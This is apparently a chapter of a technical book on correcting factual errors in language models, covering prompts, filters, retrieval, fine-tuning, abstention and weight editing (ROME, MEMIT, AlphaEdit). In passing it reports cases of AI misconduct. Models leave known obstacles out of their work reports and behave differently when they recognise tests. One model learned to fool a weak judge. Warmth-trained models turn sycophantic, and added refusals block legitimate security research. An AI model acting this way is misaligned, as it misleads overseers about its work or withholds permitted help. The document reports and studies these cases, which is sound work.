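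Diagnosing the cause of an error narrows the choice of fix. If the model lacks a fact, telling it to be accurate won't help, but giving it a current document might. If it has the fact but fails to recall it, fine-tuning on similar questions could work. None of the six fixes is well suited to a model that misreads its sources, although a filter that checks each claim against the cited passage would catch some of those errors. Developers also combine fixes, typically starting with a quick one while they prepare a more thorough one.

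### Instructions and filters

When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it knew that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* from the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the two models.

An instruction to list every obstacle would suit this fault, because the model already has the information. If a file was missing, for example, the record of the model's work shows that, and the model only has to report it. An instruction changes the model's activations but not its weights, so it can make the model use information it already has. It can't supply a fact missing from both the weights and the prompt unless the instruction includes it.

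OpenAI applied this fix while it was still investigating why the omissions had increased, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The tendency remains in the weights until OpenAI retrains the models, so developers who use them without the Codex instructions should expect omissions. The system card also reports that Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so Astra's reports may be more complete in a test than in ordinary work.

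Models also don't follow every instruction. TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 followed instructions in 78.1% of especially difficult prompts, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. With earlier models, the writer had often found that asking for one missing requirement made another disappear. The writer tested GPT-6.2 by asking for a week of dinners with a budget, banned ingredients and planned leftovers, then changing one meal halfway through. The model kept to the other conditions without a reminder. That was a single conversation, but an engineer can test a system prompt in the same way, by adding the new instruction and retesting all the old ones.

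An instruction that works on one model may be wrong for the next. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to the new model, because its answers are already shorter by default. An instruction written to correct a wordy model could make a brief one omit important information, possibly including a warning that the answer is uncertain.

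An instruction is easy to remove. When OpenAI told Codex to stop mentioning goblins, it also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction.

An output filter checks the finished answer instead. It can be a simple rule or one of the detectors described earlier, and it may block the answer, replace it with "I don't know" or send it to a person. Filters are most useful where a rule can define the error exactly. For example, the hospital could run its few lines of written rules alongside the screening network and send every disagreement to the physicist, regardless of what the network had failed to learn.

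Ordinary language is harder to filter. If an engineer blocks every answer that calls Keir Starmer the prime minister, the filter also blocks the right answer to a question about June 2025, and it misses "Starmer, who leads the British government". A detector that scores meaning would handle both cases better, but it also makes mistakes. Obeso and colleagues' probe blocked many correct answers along with the hallucinations.

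### Supplying the facts at the time of the question

For an outdated fact, retrieval is usually the most natural fix. The engineer keeps current documents outside the model, and the software searches them and adds relevant passages to the prompt. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, describe a simple version:

1. Store each new fact as plain text.
2. When a question arrives, search for the stored texts closest to it.
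3. Ask the model whether any of them is relevant to the question.
4. If so, put the relevant text and the question in the prompt. If not, put in only the question.

The third step limits side effects by sending unrelated questions to the original model with no extra text, so those answers should stay the same. He and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using made-up facts that contradict what the models had learned. They compared it with ten methods that mostly write new facts into the network or attach them to it. None of the ten did well on every measure, and many got much worse as the number of new facts grew. Retrieval gave more balanced results and required no training.

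The stored text may not cover what the user asks. If the only stored fact is that Andy Burnham is prime minister, the model can answer "Who is the prime minister?", but to answer "Where did the prime minister go to university?" it must combine that fact with information about Burnham from its training. Nobody can collect every consequence of a change in advance, as He et al. point out. The search can also miss the right text, or the model can wrongly treat that text as irrelevant. In either case, the user gets the old error with no sign that the fix failed.

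Some errors remain even when the model has the right files, as Sánchez's test with made-up financial files showed. The AA-AnalystAgent benchmark consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, which the model has to work out from expenditure reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five attempts.

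Fewer than 37.5% of its answers may have been wrong. A model with a 91% chance of being right on each attempt would get the same score, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. So would a model that always answered the same 62.5% of questions correctly and always failed on the rest. The next fix depends on which model it resembles more. Asking several times and comparing the answers would catch many of the first model's errors, but the second model's answers might agree and still be wrong.

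### Why a local lesson has distant effects

Fine-tuning makes a fix part of the model, so it works without a longer prompt or a search. But every answer uses the same weights, and the fine-tuning examples usually cover only the behaviour the engineer wants to change.

Suppose a model has three weights, u, v and w. The score of the right answer to question A is u + v, and the score of a wrong answer to question B is v + w. A training step on question A raises u and v by 0.1 each, which raises the score of A's right answer by 0.2. It also raises the score of B's wrong answer by 0.1, although no training example mentioned B. In general, for a small step:

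change in B's score ≈ −η (∇ℓ · ∇g)

Here η is the step size, ℓ is the loss on the training example and g is the score of the answer to B. The product of the two gradients is zero only if A and B depend on different weights, or if the effects on the weights they share cancel. With billions of weights, most of these effects are small and many cancel, which is why fine-tuning often works well. But training won't correct a change in the answer to B unless something in the training set penalises it. A common precaution is to mix in examples of behaviour that should stay the same, though this protects only what those examples represent.

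Teaching a model missing facts in this way can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer questions without documents and varied the share of examples containing facts that the model didn't know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than ones that agreed with its existing knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. After teaching the model 1,000 new facts, the engineer may therefore find that it gets more of the old ones wrong.

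Gekhman and colleagues tested a common suspicion that training a model to give an answer it has no basis for may teach it to give baseless answers in general, not just the particular fact. Their results support the view that models acquire most facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better. If so, fine-tuning is a better fix for failed recall than for missing knowledge. Because models learn unfamiliar examples slowly, stopping training before they memorise them may limit the harm, but then they don't learn the new facts either.

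Later work has added two possible mechanisms, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises. Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, it imitates the replies it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. After training on the new prime minister, for instance, a model might start to write "Burnham" in answers about other politicians. The 2025 paper also criticises most earlier experiments for mixing several types of knowledge in the training data, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the harm.

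### Warmer answers, more errors

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when the training data contains no new facts. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer for an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), describes the experiment in detail.

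The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had a model rewrite each of the chatbots' 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies. They tested the original and warm models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories.

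The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions, and averaged 7.4 after adjusting for differences between models and tests. The abstract's much higher range of 10 to 30 points probably refers to particular models under the worst conditions. The Indian Express reported that the warm models were 60% more likely to be wrong. That figure averages relative increases, so tests on which the original models made few errors have a large effect on it. For example, a rise from 5% to 10% counts as a 100% increase.

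The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user wrote. It was 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without any personal remark. It was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

Several other explanations could account for these results, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked the main ones:

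- **General damage from fine-tuning.** Scores on MMLU and on a set of mathematics problems hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Weaker safety training.** The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- **Shorter answers.** The warm models wrote less, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
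- **Any change of style.** The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Compared with the originals, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

The cold style is the most informative control because only the style of the replies differed. But it covers only two models and doesn't fully separate warmth from agreement. The rewriting instructions were to use "validating language", and a model trained to validate feelings may also validate beliefs. This distinction may not matter much to a developer, since friendly chatbots usually do both. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that they used smaller and older models than the leading ones, so the size of the effect may differ in current products.

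A system prompt that asked for warmth had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. An instruction about tone can therefore reduce accuracy too, although deleting it removes the problem. Noticing the problem is harder than fixing it, because a team that changed its chatbot's tone and then ran only MMLU would in most cases have seen nothing wrong.

### Training a model to abstain

Kang and colleagues' finding suggests a better use for unfamiliar questions. If a model imitates the replies it learned to give to such questions, the developer can make that reply "I don't know". A simple procedure is to ask the model each training question several times. The developer keeps the correct answer in the training example if the model is usually right, and replaces it with "I don't know" if the model is usually wrong. Fine-tuning on both kinds of example should teach the model to connect its own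 signs of ignorance with declining to answer.

The cost is that it also declines questions that it would have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions, 700 rightly and 300 wrongly. After the training it declines 250 of the questions it used to get wrong, but also 100 that it used to get right. It now gives 600 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so the share of its answers that are wrong falls from 30% to about 8%. Using the earlier scoring rule, which takes off L points for a wrong answer, the change in score is:

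250L − 100

The trade is worth making if L is above 0.4, meaning a wrong answer does more than 40% as much harm as a right one does good. A medical service would easily accept it, but the developers of a trivia game might not, because players would notice 350 refusals.

If the training examples contain only obscure questions, the model could learn to decline whenever a name looks unfamiliar. It would then still invent papers by Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar, and might refuse an easy question about somebody obscure even if the answer is in the prompt. The developer therefore needs examples that pair familiar names with questions the model can't answer, and unfamiliar names with a document that contains the answer. The labels are also specific to one model. A stronger model can answer more of the questions, so training it on the old examples would teach it to decline questions it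 can answer.

OpenAI met the same kind of drawback when it made GPT-6.2 refuse more high-risk cybersecurity requests by default. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges the change blocks some legitimate research and makes the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The model refuses these requests because they are dangerous, not because it doesn't know the answer, but in both cases the developer is changing when the model declines, and the model can't tell exactly which requests it should decline.

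### Changing the reward or starting again

The effect of fine-tuning on abstentions may not last if the next round of reinforcement learning scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. When a reward has caused a fault, the developer also needs to change the reward, but the new one can have its own loopholes. In OpenAI's experiment with confessions, a model learned to fool a weak judge, and its answers got worse as its scores improved. A reward that relies on an automatic fact checker could similarly favour false claims that the checker misses.

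The correction may also come too late for the next model, as it did with GPT-5.5 and the goblins.

A full retrain makes sense when the fault comes from pretraining data that the developer can identify and remove. It is by far the slowest fix, and because it replaces all the weights, it can also change behavior that was already correct. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and their accuracy on altered images varied widely. If the developer has misjudged the cause, the new model may learn the same fault again.

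### A Go program that keeps losing in the same way

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has received several of these fixes for one weakness. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. Researchers trained an attacking program that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. People can copy the trick and can easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

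Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was to train a new program from scratch with a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, because a convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might have trouble judging a large ring.

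The first two defences worked against the attacks used in training. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and in the arms race it usually beat every earlier attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
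| Extra positions including newer attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Arms race, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Arms race, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo already plays at a superhuman level with 64 positions per move, so it had ample computing time in all these games. All five attackers again used a ring, varying its size or the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. The training had taught KataGo to recognise particular rings, but not the general pattern. The new network shows how a full retrain can fail. The researchers had replaced a plausible cause of the weakness, but the program still learned by playing against itself, which they now consider a likelier cause.

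The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But the attacker needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, so an opponent with modest resources could still beat KataGo at the lower setting.

Most chatbot users are not looking for weak points, and a fix that covers the questions they usually ask may serve them well. But millions of people wording their questions differently will still come across cases the engineer never tried. Tseng and colleagues found that training against a known attack took little computation, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make the program fully robust. Building that collection would take much more computation, since finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much as training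 KataGo to resist them.

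## Editing the weights directly

Fine-tuning adjusts nearly all the weights. Editing is more direct, because the engineer computes a change for one fact, such as who the UK's prime minister is, and adds it to a small part of the network. On a model with 7 billion parameters, He and colleagues timed three well-known editing methods at roughly 10 to 16 seconds per fact.

The appeal of editing weights directly is locality, the degree to which a fix leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. An ideal edit would replace Keir Starmer with Andy Burnham and change only what follows from that. Current methods are good at making the new answer more probable in the sentence used for the edit. They do much worse when the model has to write out a full answer or draw a conclusion from the new fact, and worse still after hundreds of edits.

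### A layer as a store of keys and values

The best-known methods build on the proposal by Meng and colleagues that MLPs in the middle layers look up what the model has learned about a subject. An MLP, also called a feed-forward layer, has two tables of weights. The first table and a simple nonlinear function turn the incoming activations into a longer list, k. The second table, W, turns k into the MLP's output:

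v = Wk

In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 numbers and v has 1,600, so W has about 10 million weights.

On this view, k is a key and v is the value stored under it. At the last token of "Space Needle", k is a pattern that identifies the building, and Wk carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. All the pairs share the matrix W, whereas a database would keep each one in its own row. If two keys point in similar directions, changing the value for one also changes the value for the other.

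### ROME: writing one fact

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in a single layer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the name "Space Needle" after each of about 50 short random texts. Record k at the last token of the name each time, and average the results. This is the new key, k*.
2. Search for an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the real output at that token. The search also penalises changes in what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building remains a tower. The result is the new value, v*.
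3. Change W to a new table W' in which k* retrieves v*, with as little effect as possible on the other pairs.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K be a table with the existing keys as its columns, and V a table with their values. The problem is then:

minimise ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*

The double bars stand for the sum of the squared errors. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made the old table W the best fit to the existing pairs. At the best fit, the slope of the error is zero, which gives WKKᵀ = VKᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The constraint adds a term to this condition:

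W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Λ is a list of unknown numbers, one for each entry of v*. Subtracting the old condition from the new one, and writing C for KKᵀ, leaves (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

To find Λ, put this W' into the constraint W'k* = v* and solve:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the engineer wants and the one the layer currently returns. The denominator is a number that scales the update to close the gap exactly. C measures how strongly the existing keys lie along each direction, and multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from the directions where they are strongest. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running the model on Wikipedia text.

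For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is zero only if k is at right angles to C⁻¹k*.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign a low probability, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one. In GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded for 100% of the edited sentences and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements was just as successful on the edited sentences, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

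### A two-dimensional example

The side effect is easy to see in a layer whose keys and values each contain two numbers. In this example, W and C are both the identity matrix I, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer returns every key unchanged. The engineer wants the layer to return v* = (0, 1) for the key k* = (1, 0).

The gap v* − Wk* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The update subtracts 1 from the first weight in the top row and adds 1 to the first weight in the bottom row, so the new table W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

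The edit succeeds, because W'k* is (0, 1). But an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). This key overlaps with k* by 0.6, so its output shifts by 0.6 times the change intended for k*.

### MEMIT: writing thousands of facts

ROME solves the problem for one new pair. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many pairs at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the two methods have the same goal, but ROME requires the new pair to be exact while MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs. Its update to a layer is:

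Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the new keys as columns, and R holds the gaps between the wanted and current values. C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, but it includes a constant factor that sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones. In the two-dimensional example with C₀ = I, MEMIT would close only half of the gap. The edited key would return (0.5, 0.5), and the unrelated key would return (0.3, 1.1).

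MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it uses layers 3 to 8. The first layer closes a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest. The engineer recomputes the activations after each layer, because a change in one layer affects all the later ones.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" used MEMIT to write 10,000 true facts into GPT-J. The model then answered 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of rephrased ones correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, only 21.0% of the edits worked, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

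### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the part of the update that would affect protected keys. It multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔPk = 0 for every protected key k. Adding ΔP to the weights W then leaves Wk unchanged for those keys.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the engineer protects (0.6, 0.8). The part of k* at right angles to this key is (0.64, −0.48). An update in that direction that still closes the whole gap produces a table with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25):

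| Key | Original output | After the ROME edit | After the projected edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), protected | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Protecting the other key makes the update 25% larger, because only part of k* can carry the change. The more similar the two keys are, the larger the update must be. If they overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, the update would have to be about seven times as large as one without protection, and it could do more damage to any key that the engineer had not protected. AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so in this tiny example its formula would close only 39% of the gap.

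In a real layer, hardly any direction is completely unused, because Fang and colleagues take their protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They therefore treat directions that the keys barely use as free, which makes the protection approximate.

In a test of 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made 98.9% of the new answers more probable than the old ones, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. For similar subjects, the true answer remained the more probable one in 67.9% of cases, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the 89.5% before editing. The proof that outputs stay the same applies only to the protected keys, which evidently did not include those for many of these similar subjects.

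### What happens under realistic tests

Most of the results so far come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly on three standard quizzes and used six editing methods to correct the answers one at a time, starting each edit from the original model. When asked the questions in the usual way, the edited models answered only 38.5% correctly on average, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%.

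The new questions were not the main reason, because success fell almost as far on an older set of questions when Yang and colleagues changed only the way they tested the model. The usual tests differ from ordinary use in four ways:

- The test question is identical to the one in the edit, with no instructions before it.
- After each token of the answer, the test supplies the correct token before the model predicts the next one. This is called teacher forcing. If the model gets the first word of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" wrong, it still gets "Wilhelm" as a hint for the second.
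- The test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one.
- The score is the share of matching tokens, so a wrong name that shares a word with the right one gets partial credit.

Yang and colleagues removed these conditions on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The last column is a method that fine-tunes part of the model on the new fact:

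| Test | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| No teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| A language model marks the answer right or wrong | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The answer continues until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

The last change has the largest effect. Edited models often write the right answer and then keep going. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, gave the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The repetition is more bad writing than factual error, and a tolerant reader might accept it. The second answer is wrong, but the usual test would have marked it correct.

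The edited models were small and are several years old, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. But the tests inflate results for models of any size, because they feed the model the correct answer one token at a time, which users can't do.

### Consequences that stay the same

If the president of the United States changes, so does the first lady. Cohen and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to measure them. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) used it in *ChainEdit* to test the weight-editing method MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. After the edits, the model reproduced 99.8% of the edited facts but got only 18.6% of their logical consequences right.

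This is unsurprising given the equations, because ROME and MEMIT change what the layer returns for the key of one subject, and a question about the first lady produces a different key. Meng and colleagues note that even a reversed sentence needs a separate edit, as with "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle."

Benz and colleagues found another sign that an edited fact differs from a learned one. They used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely next token at layer 24, 15 layers before South Africa first appeared in the original model. The edit seems to produce the answer early, without using the model's normal way of recalling a birthplace.

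Dong and colleagues tried to fix this by editing the consequences too. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for rules such as "the father's spouse is the mother", and kept those that the language model also rated as generally true. For each edit, they used the rules to derive further facts and wrote them all together with MEMIT. This raised the score on logical consequences from 18.6% to 58.7%.

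It also lowered the success rate of the original edits from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works poorly when several facts share a subject. A modified version of MEMIT raised the rate to 98.2%. But rules can't settle every case. If an engineer records that Alice and Carol are siblings, either Alice's father or Carol's may need to change, and the edit doesn't determine which.

The benchmark may account for part of the low score. Some of its questions depend on a second fact, such as which city a university is in, and the model may have that fact wrong for reasons unrelated to the edit. Dong and colleagues made versions of the benchmark that remove or supply such facts.

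### When one edit wrecks the model

Benz and colleagues also used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". This single edit raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text fiftyfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A fiftyfold rise means the model gives the actual next token, on average, a fiftieth of the probability it gave before.

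Two equally false edits, one placing Sri Lanka to the south of Australia and the other making Paris the capital of Germany, did no such harm. The difference lies in the form of the sentence. "China" is a single token at the start of the prompt. "Sri Lanka" is also at the start but has more than one token, and the subject "Germany" comes later in "The capital of Germany is".

The denominator of Λ explains the collapse. If k* is the same key in both places, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is always positive. ROME's original code mixed two versions of the key, one averaged over texts with words before the subject and one from the bare prompt. These are usually similar, but a single-token subject at the start of a prompt has an unusual key, and the mixed denominator can then come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In the China edit, the denominator was about a thousand times below its normal range and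 the update about a thousand times above its own.

A corrected version, R-ROME, uses the key consistently, and making the China edit with it no longer damages the model. Yang and colleagues used R-ROME in the Mirage study, so this bug can't have caused the poor results there.

### Damage that accumulates

A company would rarely make only one edit, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and tested the model at the end. The average success rate was about 10%. With ROME and MEMIT it was 0.2% or less. The fine-tuning method kept between 23% and 53% of its edits, depending on the model, but changed at least 80% of the answers to unrelated questions.

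To see when the edits disappeared, they wrote 100 facts with MEMIT in five batches of 20. The first batch initially worked well but declined sharply as they added the others, and the later batches were less successful from the start. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found a similar pattern over 2,000 single edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, and performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily throughout. The model forgot only about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

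Editing also damages other skills, which the usual tests miss because they cover only facts. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, found that mathematics and programming collapse long before general language ability. They attribute this to the Wikipedia text that most editing methods use to estimate C or choose the protected keys. Wikipedia contains little code or arithmetic, so the directions that matter for those skills look unused, and the editing method writes into them.

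They tested this on OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. After 2,000 MEMIT edits with C estimated from Wikipedia, the model solved 35.2% of a set of school mathematics problems. With C estimated from a sample of its own pretraining text, it solved 48.5%, although slightly fewer of the edits worked.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Kwon and colleagues generated the sample with the model, starting each text from one random token. When they started from the usual beginning-of-text marker instead, too many of the texts were chat replies that opened with words like "Certainly!". The sampling takes about two hours and is needed only once per model. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3 8B still solved 79.9% of the mathematics problems when the protected keys came from this sample, compared with 10.9% when they came from Wikipedia. Much of the damage that researchers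 have attributed to editing therefore comes from poorly chosen protected keys.

### Does locating the fact help?

ROME is based on the idea that causal tracing shows where a fact is stored and therefore where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* According to Benz and colleagues' summary, the layer where an edit works best was largely unrelated to the layer that tracing identifies.

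The Musk edit is a small example. Tracing pointed to layer 7, but Benz and colleagues edited layer 17, the default in their software, and the edit worked. Editing layer 7 gave similar results.

This doesn't fully contradict Meng and colleagues, who found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best around layer 18, in the region that tracing highlights on average. The average may show where edits tend to work in a given model but not which layer to choose for a particular fact. An edit can also succeed in the wrong layer because every layer adds to the same list of numbers, so a strong enough push towards "Germany" reaches the later layers whichever layer adds it.

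This means that a successful edit doesn't confirm a diagnosis. It also means that trying several layers on a few test facts is more useful than tracing for choosing which layer to edit.

### Better editors and predicted side effects

Researchers have tried to reduce the side effects of editing. One method, RECT, keeps only the largest changes in an update and sets the rest to zero. Fang and colleagues tested it with 2,000 edits to Llama 3, using a set of ordinary questions. The model edited with RECT answered 86.1% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 34.6% for MEMIT, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was almost unchanged.

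Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, repeat the edit until the layer's real output is nearly as good as the ideal one. With 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, four rounds of MEMIT raised the success rate from 79.0% to 99.7% but lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts from 75.0% to 68.7%. But on Llama 2, a second round cut success from 91.7% to 14.3% and raised perplexity from 42 to over 9,000. An engineer who repeats an edit therefore needs to check the model after every round.

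Their second idea is to include a neighbouring fact in the search for the new value. When they change the maker of the iPad to Honda, for example, the search also rewards the model for still naming Apple as the maker of the iPhone. This reduced unwanted changes to neighbouring facts by up to 6 percentage points.

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model to estimate in advance which facts an edit is likely to disturb. The method records the activations for two facts at one middle layer and calculates the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between the two keys was 0.6, which was also the fraction of the change that reached the unrelated key.

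Tests of the method used five editors on three models, with 1,000 pairs that each contained an edited fact and another fact. The rank correlation between the cosine and the change in the model's output for the other fact was between 0.70 and 0.92. A slower method that compares gradients had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

These correlations may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects. Most facts in a random sample would probably change very little, which would make them harder to rank. A large change in output also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. But the method is fast enough to rank thousands of facts before an edit, so an engineer could protect or retest the highest-ranked ones.

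### Repairs with a guarantee

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes how to prove that a repair to a small network works. This is difficult because changing a weight can switch later units on or off, so the output doesn't change linearly with the weight. The method avoids this problem by keeping two copies of the network. One uses the original weights to determine which units are on, and the other uses the repaired weights to compute the values.

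If the pattern of active units is held fixed, the output depends linearly on any change to a single layer. A requirement such as "the right label must score higher than every other label" then becomes a set of linear inequalities. A standard solver finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies them all, or determines that no such change exists.

The method can also cover infinitely many inputs. For the hospital's screening network with the outdated spinal cord rule, an engineer could require a positive score for every request whose cord limit is between 0.1 and 3 Gy below the floor, with the other numbers fixed. These requests lie on a line that divides into a finite number of pieces, and the score changes at a constant rate along each piece. If the score is positive at both ends of a piece, it is positive everywhere in between.

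The guarantee applies only to the inputs that the engineer specifies, and the repair may still cause errors on others. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of inputs that vary. Language models pose a more basic problem. Nobody can describe "every question about the prime minister" as a region with straight edges, so an engineer could apply the method only to a list of particular prompts.

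### Editing the weights or supplying the fact

Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids most of these problems. The table shows part of He and colleagues' comparison of editing with retrieval, for 839 made-up facts added to Llama 3.1 8B one after another. The figures are percentages, and the unedited model got 7.9% of the consequences right:

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Other facts preserved | Consequences |
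|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| Fact in the prompt | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

GRACE leaves the weights unchanged and stores replacement activations for the edited questions. It works almost perfectly when the user repeats an edited question exactly, but almost never when the wording changes.

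AlphaEdit did much worse here than in Fang and colleagues' own test, where it succeeded on 98.9% of edits. The two tests used different models and facts. They also judged success differently, since He and colleagues required the model to write the answer itself. AlphaEdit is also sensitive to its settings. It scored zero on all four measures on Llama 2, a model for which its developers had not tuned those settings.

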